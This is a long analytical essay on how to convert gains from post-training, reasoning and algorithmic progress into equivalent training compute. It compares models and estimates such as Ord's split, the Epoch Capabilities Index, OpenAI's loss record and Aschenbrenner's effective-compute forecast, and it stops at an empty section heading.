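But even with thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as much as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The philosopher Toby Ord therefore used the same data to compare the two models at equal length. He found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of tokens it wrote. He extended this line to the length of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers and measured how far the older model's score fell below it. He attributed that gap to training and the rest of the improvement to longer answers.

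| Benchmark | Gain at equal length (points) | Gain from longer answers (points) | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

The straight line is least reliable on the mock AIME, where the older model's score was close to zero. Ord found that using S-shaped curves changed the split, but the gain at equal length was still much smaller than the gain from longer answers.

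We can convert his split into rough compute multipliers if we assume that the total gain was equivalent to 10x compute on every benchmark and that plain models' scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. The gain at equal length would then be equivalent to 2.4x compute on GPQA Diamond, 1.5x on MATH and only 1.2x on the mock AIME.

The training mattered because it taught the model to make good use of answers up to 30 times as long. Claude 3.5 Sonnet might have gained little from simply writing more. Most of the improvement required both the training and the longer answers. However, calling all of it "training compute" obscures the extra compute used to answer every question. A forecast for answers of the same length as before should therefore count the gain as much less than 10x.

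Turning thinking off is also an imperfect way to isolate the effect of training, because training can change how a model behaves with thinking off. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to Qwen3 models with thinking turned off. The 8B model's accuracy rose from 17% to 43%, but its answers grew from about 2,700 to 7,200 tokens and became more like those it wrote with thinking on. Its internal activity also moved 56% of the way towards its activity with thinking on.

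### GPT-4.5 as a test

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, offers a way to check whether reasoning gains are interchangeable with pretraining. It had a much larger pretraining run than earlier OpenAI models but was not trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) describes pretraining and reasoning as "two axes of intelligence". If reasoning gains converted to pretraining at a single rate, a reasoning model's advantage over GPT-4o would equal the same amount of pretraining on every test.

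The table combines OpenAI's scores from that announcement, *simple-evals* and OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025). It includes o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, because these sources give no AIME score for o1.

| Score (%) | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o1 | o3-mini (high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 9.3 | 36.7 | – | 87.3 |
| GPQA (science) | 53.1 | 69.5 | 75.7 | 77.2 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 40.1 | 62.5 | 42.6 | 13.8 |
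| PersonQA (facts about people) | 28 | 78 | 55 | – |

On science questions, o1's gain over GPT-4o was 1.4 times as large as GPT-4.5's, but on SimpleQA it was only a ninth as large. On AIME, o3-mini's gain over GPT-4o was 2.8 times as large as GPT-4.5's.

If GPT-4.5 had ten times GPT-4o's training compute, and the scores of models without reasoning training rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute, then reasoning training would be equivalent to increasing training compute by about 700x on AIME, 24x on GPQA, 3.5x on PersonQA and 1.3x on SimpleQA. These multipliers differ too much for any single value to come close to fitting all four benchmarks.

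The tenfold figure is uncertain. The blogger tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, puts GPT-4.5's pretraining compute at ten times the original GPT-4's, while Epoch AI, estimating from benchmark scores, puts it at only 1.7 times GPT-4o's. With a ratio of 1.7, the four multipliers would fall to about 4.4x, 2.1x, 1.3x and 1.1x. Their order would be the same, and the largest would still be about four times the smallest.

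Factual recall probably benefits less from reasoning training than maths does, because a model can build a maths answer from steps it already knows but can't work out an obscure date or name it never learned. o3-mini's very low SimpleQA score mostly reflects its size, not damage from reasoning training. OpenAI reports an even lower score, 9.5%, for GPT-4o mini, a small model without reasoning training.

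Even within coding, the exchange rate between post-training gains and pretraining compute can change sign from one benchmark to another. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing problems in existing software, OpenAI reports 30.7% for GPT-4o, 38.0% for GPT-4.5 and 61.0% for o3-mini. On SWE-Lancer Diamond, which uses freelance programming jobs, GPT-4o scored 23.3%, GPT-4.5 32.6% and o3-mini 10.8%. o3-mini's size may again partly explain its low score, but a forecaster who had only the SWE-bench results would wrongly expect it to beat GPT-4.5 on SWE-Lancer too.

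Comparing GPT-4.5 with GPT-4 does not isolate the effect of pretraining, because OpenAI also changed the architecture, optimisation methods and post-training. To estimate what compute alone would do, tmychow drew a reference curve from eight Llama 3 models that Meta had released within eight months. GPT-4.5 did at least as well as this curve predicted for a model with ten times GPT-4's compute. One reader objected that post-training had improved between the generations and might have focused more on the tests used, which nobody could check without the base models. The comparison could also understate what pretraining contributed. Redwood Research suggests that OpenAI probably did not apply reinforcement learning to GPT-4.5 very effectively, because doing so is inconvenient with such a large model.

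More pretraining also raised the cost of each answer. *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* (Willison, 2025) reports that GPT-4.5 cost $150 per million output tokens at launch, compared with $60 for o1 and $10 for GPT-4o. For the price of one GPT-4.5 answer, a customer could buy an o1 answer two and a half times as long. Although prices are only a rough guide to compute, comparing models of different sizes at equal answer length, as Ord did for two similar models, would understate how much compute the larger one uses.

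### Why GPT-5 used less training compute

GPT-5, released in August 2025, outperformed GPT-4.5 on many tasks, including coding and search, though OpenAI probably trained it with less compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI got better returns from expanding post-training on a smaller model.

Before reasoning models, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Tripling post-training compute therefore added only about 2% to the total, but with reasoning methods it was at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. In the article's example, a model costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With reasoning methods, the same $2 million of post-training could give equal performance after only $20 million of pretraining, reducing the total from $202 million to $22 million.

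This tenfold saving does not independently confirm the earlier 10x estimate, because Ho is an author of both pieces. A footnote describes the figure as rough, based on limited data and varying by benchmark. GPT-5 may also have benefited from six more months of progress in pretraining methods. The comparison covers only the final training runs. OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more total compute than developing GPT-4.5.

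OpenAI could in principle have given GPT-4.5 the same post-training. Epoch AI suggests that this would have required too many slow experiments on a very large model, and training data that OpenAI did not yet have. OpenAI also had competitive reasons not to wait. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, says he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller Claude model.

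Adding the two kinds of gain can mislead a forecast. In early 2025, a forecaster could have added a tenfold gain from reasoning training to GPT-4.5's larger pretraining run and predicted a model with both. Such a model might have been possible eventually, but OpenAI wasn't ready to build it. Its next flagship had the reasoning training but a smaller total training run than GPT-4.5.

The gains that took little compute also had a limit. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of pretraining compute, it would match pretraining compute after eight months. At that point, tripling it would double total training compute, and the extra operations would belong in the hardware part of a forecast.

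### One base model, before and after

In most of these comparisons, the base model is unknown. METR (2024), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, avoided this problem because it had access to a version of GPT-4 with no post-training. It tested several versions of GPT-4 as agents, which use tools and take many steps to complete a task. The 195 tasks included fixing servers, building a simple website and answering difficult science questions with a web browser.

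The base model completed 5% of the tasks, even with an example of agent behaviour in its prompt. OpenAI's June 2023 version completed 30% in the same simple scaffolding. METR then added better tools and prompts, and a second model that chose the best of eight possible actions at every step. METR had trained this second model on 8,947 human ratings. The full system completed 38%.

The last 8 points were not statistically significant, and each score had a margin of error of about 6 points. METR may have overestimated the larger gain, because it spent only a day or two on the base model's prompt and favoured tasks where it expected these agents to have some success. But it could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's limited public service, so a developer with full access might have got more from the model.

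The share of tasks completed rose 7.6-fold, from 5% to 38%, but this can't be converted into a CEG because METR had no reference curve showing how base models' scores rise with compute. If base models gained 25 percentage points per OOM of compute, the CEG would be about 1.3 OOMs, or a factor of 20. If they gained 5 points per OOM, it would be 6.6 OOMs, or a factor of about 4 million. One base model's score isn't enough to determine which rate is right.

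The percentages also depend on which tasks METR included. If it had added 195 impossible tasks with the same total weight as the existing ones, the scores would have been 2.5% and 19%. The gain in points would have halved, but matching the full system would still have required a base model of the same size, so the CEG would not have changed.

In METR's one comparison with scale, the gain from OpenAI's post-training was about as large as the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in the full system. This is not a compute multiplier, because both models had already been post-trained and METR had put more effort into improving its GPT-4 agents.

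### Comparisons from 2026

Developers of open models often publish the base model alongside the finished one, which allows many comparisons like METR's. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) compared official base models with the best results that post-trained models had reached with similar pretraining compute. The base models nearly matched those results on MMLU-Pro, which relies heavily on knowledge, but were far below them on hard maths problems and instruction following. GPT-4.5's scores show the same pattern. The paper's comparison exaggerates the typical gain from post-training, because it compares ordinary base models with the best post-trained ones.

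In the same data, base models with more compute sometimes scored lower than base models with less, especially when the models came from different families. An enhanced model's score may therefore correspond to several amounts of base-model compute, or to none.

Some newer models let users switch reasoning on and off without changing the parameters, so pretraining and training data stay the same. *UniDial-EvalKit* (2026) tested Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6 27B on conversation benchmarks. Reasoning raised most of their scores but made their outputs 3.7 and 5.5 times as long, respectively. Because the inputs averaged about 9,000 tokens, the total tokens each model processed rose by only about 10% and 18%. Reasoning can therefore add relatively little compute when inputs are long and outputs are short, but a great deal when a model works through a short maths problem.

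*SyntaxBench* (2026) tested the same two models on tasks that involve individual letters, such as recognising palindromes. Gemma did about equally well with thinking on or off, perhaps because its score was already nearly perfect. Qwen did worse on palindromes with thinking on, so the multiplier for switching it on would be below 1.

These comparisons measure the benefit of thinking for a model that has already had reasoning training. They leave out how that training changed the model's answers with thinking off, which is the effect that most resembles an improvement in training.

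Comparisons of the strongest commercial models have the opposite problem, since almost everything differs between the models. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* includes a September 2026 comparison on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Astra set a record in maths but trailed Fable on software engineering, 164 to 167. If these gaps were converted into training compute, Astra would be ahead overall and behind on software engineering, and neither figure would show how much of the gap came from pretraining.

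### What pairs of products can establish

A comparison between two released models can disprove a general claim, such as that reasoning training is equivalent to a single amount of extra pretraining. A reasoning model that beats GPT-4.5 at maths but loses to it on factual recall would be a counterexample. This holds even if the models' compute is undisclosed, because only the order of the scores matters. Comparisons can also show that a large gain is possible on a particular task, which may be all that someone assessing a specific danger needs to know.

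Comparisons between released models are much less useful for predicting how a gain will change with scale. If o1-mini started from GPT-4o mini, reasoning training raised the small model's GPQA score by 20 points, from 40% to 60%. The gain from GPT-4o to o1 was 23 points, which suggests that size made little difference. But replacing o1-mini with the newer o3-mini raises the small model's gain to 37 points, so the small model seems to benefit more than the large one. The two small reasoning models had different training recipes, and OpenAI has not confirmed the starting point of either.

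Even correct starting points would give only the gain in points at two sizes. Converting those gains into multipliers would require the slope of the reference curve at each size, which would take scores from several more base models that OpenAI has never released. Ord points out that people inside the leading companies could easily do his analysis with the right pair of models. For outsiders, the main alternative is to pool scores from many models and use statistics to separate the effects of compute, methods and time.

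## Statistical estimates across many models

Researchers need data on many models, not just a single pair, to estimate how fast training methods improve overall. They use each model's training compute, measured capability and release date to estimate software progress, the factor by which the training compute needed for a given capability falls each year. "Software" here includes better data as well as better algorithms. Central estimates range from about 3x to 60x a year. They differ partly in whether they include gains from post-training, and a forecaster who overlooks this can count those gains twice.

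### The least compute that reaches a given score

The simpler method is to pick a level of capability and track the least compute any model has needed to reach it. Suppose the first model to score 50 on a test used 10^25 FLOP in January 2024, another used 3 × 10^24 in July, and a third used 10^24 in January 2025. The compute needed fell by one order of magnitude (OOM) in a year, so software progress was 10x.

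Aaron Scher used this method in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. He combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with benchmark index scores for models from 2023 to 2025, and estimated a separate rate of algorithmic progress for each capability level. The median rate was 16x a year, and a weighted average was about 60x. Taking other evidence into account, he expects about 20x over the following year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

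Each line runs through only a handful of models, so one unusual model can change the result enormously. In an essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho points out that one of Scher's capability levels implies progress of 30,000x a year. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold saving every month would compound to 5^12, or about 240 million, in a year, but OpenAI probably just had more efficient methods than xAI already.

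*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), applied the same method to ten overlapping ranges of capability. The rates ran from 2x to 400x, with a median of about 10x. Ho and his co-authors considered this analysis less reliable than their main estimate.

The method also measures how quickly developers catch up with existing models, which may differ from the rate of progress at the frontier. It counts savings from distillation, which don't necessarily help anyone reach a new level of capability.

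### Fitting capability to compute and time

The second method fits one equation to all the models. A simple version is

θ = k·ln C + g·t

where t is the release date in years and g is the yearly improvement in capability, θ, at constant compute. As before, k is the rate at which compute improves capability. A year of progress cuts the compute needed for the same θ by a factor of exp(g/k). With this equation, the Rosetta Stone paper gets 20x a year, with a 95% interval of 7x to 40x.

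The effects of compute and time are hard to separate, because newer models have usually had more compute. If the fit attributes too much of the improvement to compute, k is too high and g is too low, and both errors reduce the estimate of software progress.

For their main estimate, Ho and his co-authors therefore took k from three families of Meta's Llama models. Each family had four models of different sizes trained with the same recipe, so differences in capability within a family came mostly from compute. They then used the average k, 0.168, to calculate the part of every other model's capability that compute did not explain. Among the most capable models, this part grew by 0.297 a year, which gives exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6x a year.

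Twelve models from one company thus determine how the paper interprets all the others. The choice of family matters a great deal:

| Models used to estimate k | k | Software progress per year (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5x (2x–10x) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4x (1x–10x) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20x (7x–50x) |
| All models with compute estimates | 0.22 | 2.7x (1.1x–6.5x) |

Ho and his co-authors expect the figure in the last row to be too low, because it counts simultaneous improvements in method as gains from compute. They are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to exclude it. Tracking the models with the most efficient methods, instead of the most capable models, raises the main estimate from 6x to 9x.

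The best-known estimate comes from a 2024 paper by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, who studied prediction error in language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that pretraining became about 3x more efficient each year. Ho's essay for Epoch AI gives a 95% interval of 1.5x to 64x, based on updated data. It also lists a 2025 estimate by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker of 3x, with an interval of 2x to 40x.

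Ho's own best guess, including post-training, is 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. He finds it reassuring that several approaches point to rapid progress. He also cites OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scored far higher on the knowledge test MMLU, implying 2x to 5x a year. One difficulty he sees with his 10x figure is that it would mean a millionfold gain in efficiency between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years apart and have fairly similar designs. Ho thinks that better data, and methods that become more valuable with scale, probably explain much of the gap.

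### Disputes over the rates

The 2024 paper assumed that all developers had equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill argued that this could make its estimate much too high or too low. Suppose one company uses ten times as much compute as another and its model scores 10 points higher, but 3 of those points come from better methods. Compute is then worth 7 points per OOM, but the fitted equation gives 10. A yearly gain of 5 points at constant compute is therefore worth 0.71 OOMs, or 5.2x, but the equation gives 0.5 OOMs, or 3.2x. If the company with less compute had the better methods, the estimate would be too high instead.

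According to Ho, Whitfill's argument implies that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower than the paper's. Growth of 3x a year would fall to about 1.13x a year if its orders of magnitude were divided by nine. Ho calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal", but he still thinks progress of several times a year is likely, because other methods and individual comparisons of models support it.

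The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes doubts the fast rates for different reasons. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), he estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm have probably totaled less than 10x since 2018, or about 30% a year. This estimate excludes the switch to transformers and a correction to the balance between model size and training data. He treats better data, longer inputs and reinforcement learning as separate kinds of progress. He thinks the 2024 paper's higher rate mostly reflects the growing advantage of transformers as developers used more compute.

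One commenter replied that the paper's data include models with different amounts of compute at each date, so the fit should show no progress if later models were no better than earlier ones with the same compute. Byrnes answered that he was warning that readers could misunderstand the paper's result, not claiming that the paper contained a mistake. Ho accepts in his essay that developers may have gained much of the measured efficiency by scaling up a few older ideas.

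As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it costs $73, about 600x less than the roughly $43,000 it cost to train GPT-2 seven years earlier. He suggests that this saving might consist of 6x from cheaper hardware, 2.5x from using the hardware more efficiently, 5x from better learning algorithms and 8x from better data. Only the last two reduce the number of operations needed, and together they would account for 40x, or about 1.7x a year. The split is a guess, but it shows that training costs can fall sharply while algorithmic efficiency grows fairly slowly.

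Another commenter objected to leaving out reinforcement learning, because its benefit also amounts to a saving in compute. On this view, researchers should measure how benchmark scores, rather than prediction error, change with compute, although the result would mix the effects of algorithms and data.

### Counting post-training twice

These rates are residuals, so what they include depends on how capability is measured. A rate based on benchmarks already includes some post-training gains, so a forecaster can safely add a separate allowance for those gains only if the rate is based on prediction error.

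| Estimate | Software progress per year | Measured on | Gains from post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | 3x (95% interval 1.5x–64x) | Prediction error | Left out |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main estimate | 6x (1x–50x across model families) | Benchmarks | Partly included |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3x (95% interval 2x–40x) | Finished models | Partly included |
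| Scher, for MIRI | 16x or 60x; overall guess 20x (80% interval 2x–200x) | Benchmarks | Partly included |
| Ho's best guess, 2026 | 10x (80% interval 2x–50x) | Judgement based on several studies | Included |

Partial inclusion is a problem for forecasters because nobody knows what share of the post-training gains is included. Ho explains that there is too little public data on post-training compute to estimate progress in post-training properly. The share also depends on which models are in the data. A rate estimated mostly from 2023 chatbots would include the gains from teaching models to follow instructions, but hardly any from reasoning training.

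Some forecasts allow 3x a year for post-training, an informal figure from Anthropic. Multiplying this by the 3x estimate based on prediction error gives 9x a year, close to Ho's guess of 10x for everything together. Multiplying it by the Rosetta Stone paper's 6x gives 18x, but if that 6x already includes half of the post-training gain, measured in OOMs, the right total is 6 × 3^0.5, or about 10x. Multiplying it by Ho's 10x gives 30x, which counts all of post-training twice and would make the forecast 1.4 OOMs too high after three years.

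Even with post-training added, a rate based on prediction error could miss some of the gains from better training data. Byrnes notes that better data only slightly improve the prediction of a fixed collection of text. The same data can raise benchmark scores much more, particularly if developers chose the data with those kinds of tasks in mind.

Hardware and software gains can overlap as well. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that better methods, including more efficient use of hardware, were worth about 4x a year. Byrnes imagines a company whose chips run at 60% of their maximum speed during training. It buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and the figure drops to 40%. Engineers then bring it back to 60%. If the company counts this as a 1.5x software gain and also counts the full growth in training compute, it counts the engineers'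 work twice. Byrnes suspects Amodei's estimate includes such gains, but he can't tell how many.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index as a common currency

The ECI puts all models on one scale, so it might seem to solve the problem of converting post-training gains into compute. The Rosetta Stone paper describes a version based on 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which cover only about a fifth of the possible combinations. It estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope by finding the values that best reproduce the known scores. Because many benchmarks have some models in common, the method can compare an early model with a recent one even if they were never tested on the same benchmark.

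The fit uses no information about training compute or release dates. Even so, capability turns out to rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, offer a reason to expect this. Suppose that a model must get T pieces of text right in a row to answer a question. If L is the removable part of its loss, the chance of a fully correct answer is roughly exp(−L·T). When errors are rare, the error rate ε is about L·T. Since L equals A·C^(−α),

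log(1/ε) ≈ α·log C − log(A·T)

Each tenfold increase in compute therefore raises log(1/ε) by the same amount. The argument supports a straight line for pretraining, but it doesn't show that post-training follows the same line, because reinforcement learning can reduce errors without reducing L.

The scale has no natural unit, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These models were 0.84 apart in the paper's original units, so with a k of 0.168, one OOM of training compute corresponds to about 9 ECI points. With the k of individual Llama families, it could be from 7 to 11 points.

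We can use this rate to convert the gain from reasoning training into effective compute, with scores from Epoch AI's September 2026 data. DeepSeek's R1 scored 6.6 points above V3, the plain model it started from, worth about 0.7 OOMs, or 5x. OpenAI's o1 scored 13.6 points above the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, worth about 1.5 OOMs, or 30x. The earlier comparison of released models gave a central estimate of about 10x, which lies between the two. But even if o1 did start from GPT-4o, the highest and lowest Llama slopes give it a range of 17x to almost 120x.

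A single index also does not show which abilities improved. o1 has a higher ECI than GPT-4.5 (143 versus 138), although GPT-4.5 did far better on short factual questions. The ECI depends on which benchmarks are included, somewhat as measured inflation depends on the goods in the basket. The Rosetta Stone paper acknowledges that its benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning. Splitting one benchmark into two equal halves would double its weight, even with no change in the models.

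One number still works fairly well for many purposes. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, it accounts for an average of 71% of the variation. The exceptions follow a pattern, with Claude models doing better than predicted on the coding test SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. In a separate analysis, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI found a second component of this kind and called it "Claudiness". Ho and his co-authors also checked whether developers had trained too narrowly for well-known tests. Models' estimated capabilities were only 0.12 units, or about 3 ECI points, higher on benchmarks that leading companies report than on others, and the difference was not statistically significant.

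The paper left out agent scaffolds designed for a particular benchmark. Adding gains from such scaffolds to an ECI trend therefore carries less risk of double counting than adding gains from reasoning training, which the scores already include.

### An untested assumption about slope

Converting ECI points into OOMs at a constant rate also assumes that k stays the same as methods improve. If newer methods gain more ECI points from each OOM of compute, a 10-point gain corresponds to fewer OOMs than before.

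To test this, Ho and his co-authors wanted to compare progress at different amounts of compute. Capability should rise equally fast at 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP if the slope is constant, and faster at 10^25 if it is steepening. They concluded that they had too little data, because frontier models of the same period had used similar amounts of compute.

The estimates for narrow ranges of compute show no clear pattern. Capability rose by 1.6 units a year just above 10^23 FLOP, 0.3 around 10^24, 0.7 to 0.8 just below 10^25 and 0.2 to 0.4 just above it. It rose by 1.2 units a year around 4 × 10^26 FLOP, but that figure depends on three models. The Llama families are also inconclusive. The newest family has the flattest slope, when it should have the steepest if slopes were steepening, but each slope comes from only four models.

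### Faster progress since 2024

Among non-reasoning models, the best ECI score rose by about 6 points a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Since OpenAI's first reasoning models in September 2024, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI's September 2026 analysis. It rose almost linearly, from 137 for o1-mini to 162 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. If this trend continues, a record-setting model at the end of 2026 would score about 170, with a 90% interval of 166 to 176.

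At 9 points per OOM, 14 points a year equals about 1.5 OOMs of effective compute. Training compute has grown by about 0.7 OOMs a year, which leaves 0.8 OOMs, or between 6x and 7x, for software of all kinds. In the earlier period, 6 points a year equals only 0.65 OOMs, less than the growth in training compute, which implausibly implies that software contributed nothing. With the flatter Llama 3.1 slope, software would have contributed about 1.6x a year. Compute for these models may have grown more slowly than the general trend, or the conversion rate of 9 points per OOM may be wrong. A small error in that rate can eliminate software progress from the forecast.

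Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined the change in trend with four measures: the ECI, a mathematics index, METR's time horizon and an index based on the coding benchmark WeirdML V2. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to early data and tested them on later results. On the first three measures, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted the later results best overall. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. Several curves that steepen gradually also predicted well, so the exact shape of the acceleration is uncertain.

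The WeirdML V2 index showed no acceleration. On this test, models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use external tools. Recent reinforcement learning has not focused on these conditions. The three measures that accelerated concentrate on mathematics and programming, where programs can easily check answers. The result fits the idea that post-training gains depend on the task. But the index has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real acceleration might not show up in it.

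Even for mathematics and coding, the ECI trend can't separate the effects of better training from those of longer answers. Epoch AI notes that inference compute, reinforcement learning and the use of written reasoning all increased within the same few months. The essay *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* questions the scale itself by comparing the ECI to IQ, where equal intervals come from how the scale is constructed and need not represent equal gains in ability. It also suggests that the acceleration in both the ECI and time horizons could come from a shared flaw, since people design benchmarks in response to the models they have.

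*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a collection of short blog posts, finds that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, while Anthropic's did not do so until late 2025. One possible explanation is that Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later. If so, Whitfill's objection applies to post-training too, because an equation with one level of software quality for all companies would count an existing technique as new progress each time another company adopted it.

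### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Prediction error can measure pretraining without these complications. In November 2026, Pachocki published OpenAI's record of prediction error, hoping that developers would adopt it as a shared measure of progress. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on part of OpenAI's own codebase that the company had kept out of training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since fallen below 0.8. Perplexity, which expresses the loss as a number of equally likely options, fell from 2.7 to less than 2.3.

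Cotra and Denain, with Tom Cunningham, analysed the record for METR and fitted two straight lines to it. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. Going from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the earlier rate and about one year at the later rate. The change is more striking because, under an ordinary scaling law, loss falls more and more slowly when compute grows exponentially at a steady rate.

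Loss falls when developers use more compute as well as when they improve their methods, so a sevenfold change in the slope of the loss does not mean that software progress became seven times as fast. Converting the fall to compute also requires knowing how much of the loss no model can remove. For example, if the scaling exponent is 0.05, a fall in loss from 0.91 to 0.76 is equivalent to about 115 times the effective compute if the unremovable part is 0.2, and about 1,060 times if it is 0.4.

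The speed-up may also partly reflect delayed progress. gw (2026, *gw's Shortform*) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that when it succeeded around March 2026, it could apply two years of accumulated research and use computing capacity it already had. Spreading the fall over the whole period from February 2024 to November 2026 gives an average of about 0.06 a year, which is still 2.7 times the earlier rate but less than half the later one. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but thinks METR should have included it as the default explanation.

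Kaplan responded to OpenAI by publishing Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time. Neither curve can show gains from post-training, and written reasoning does not lower a model's perplexity either, according to overfeed.news, which cites Pachocki's post.

As a result, the ECI accelerated in 2024, while loss didn't begin to fall quickly until early 2026. From March 2023 to December 2025, the highest ECI score rose from 126 to 155, or about 3 OOMs at 9 points per OOM, while METR's line for loss fell by only about 0.06. When loss began to fall quickly, the ECI stayed close to its existing trend, at least until the summer. A forecaster who tracked only one of these measures would have missed either the 2024 acceleration or the early 2026 change in pretraining.

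Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026) estimates how much progress is not reflected in lower loss. He compared open-weight reasoning models whose base models predicted text equally well. Their ECI scores still rose over time, at 52% of the rate for the best open models (95% interval 35% to 75%). The result was similar whether he measured prediction on code, web pages or other text. If the same percentage held for the leading commercial models, about 7 of the 14 ECI points they gain each year would come from sources other than lower loss.

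That figure includes gains from giving models more time to reason as well as gains from post-training. Ivanov is also unsure whether it applies to commercial models, especially if developers limited pretraining and put more effort into everything else. But for open models, it supports adding a substantial allowance for post-training and inference to a forecast based on loss. A forecast based on the ECI already includes those gains.

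## Forecasts that count post-training gains, and what the sum does to their dates

Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Situational Awareness*, argued that AI models could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. He based this on three drivers of progress: training compute, algorithmic efficiency and "unhobbling", his word for post-training enhancements. He proposed to "trace the scaleup for each in units of effective compute", counted in orders of magnitude (OOMs). However, the total he calculated includes only training compute and algorithmic efficiency.

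### Aschenbrenner's total

| Driver | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.5–4 OOMs | 2 OOMs very likely, 3 plausible |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1–2 OOMs | 1–3 OOMs, best guess 2 |
| Total | 4.5–6 OOMs | 3–6 OOMs, best guess 5 |
| Unhobbling (no figure) | From base model to chatbot | From chatbot to agent |

The first two drivers each follow a trend of about 0.5 OOMs a year. Together they would add 4.8 OOMs between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and the end of 2027, close to the best guess of 5. But the separate estimates of 2 OOMs from hardware and 2 from algorithms add up to only 4, so reaching 5 would also require the third hardware OOM.

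Aschenbrenner counts only methods that produce better base models as algorithmic efficiency. He puts reinforcement learning from human feedback, chain of thought, tools and scaffolding under "unhobbling". He also puts longer inputs there, although he describes them as effectively a large gain in compute efficiency.

He calls unhobbling the hardest driver to quantify and concedes that "it's hard to put these on a unified effective compute scale", so he leaves it out of his total and describes it separately as "step-changes" in usefulness. He still judges the gains to be roughly as large as those from the other two drivers, based on evidence that includes the survey by Davidson and colleagues and METR's tests of GPT-4. If unhobbling matched his best guess for algorithms, it would add 2 OOMs by 2027, bringing the total to 7.

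His boldest conversion is from inference compute to training compute. He thought a chatbot in 2024 could make good use of a few hundred tokens of reasoning, which he compares to a few minutes of human thought. Millions of tokens would be like several months of work and would take about 4 OOMs more inference compute. He bases the conversion on a 2021 study of programs that play the board game Hex, in which 1.2 OOMs more compute during play helped about as much as 1 OOM more in training. If language models followed a similar rule, 4 OOMs of inference compute might equal 3 OOMs of pretraining.

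Hex has simple rules and a clear winner, so a program can search through many moves and find out which ones work, but a model writing a business plan has no such way to check its choices. The conversion rate from Cunningham and colleagues, which is also very uncertain, would make 4 OOMs of inference compute equivalent to 2 to 4 OOMs of training compute. Adding 3 OOMs would have raised Aschenbrenner's best guess from 5 OOMs to 8, but he did not add them.

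His forecast still depends on unhobbling. He expects an AI that can join a company like a remote employee, learn how the company works and complete long projects. If unhobbling falls short, he writes, the result could be expert chatbots instead of expert coworkers. Unhobbling is closer to a second requirement than to an extra OOM or two, because a better base model would not make up for having no access to a computer.

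### How it became half an OOM a year

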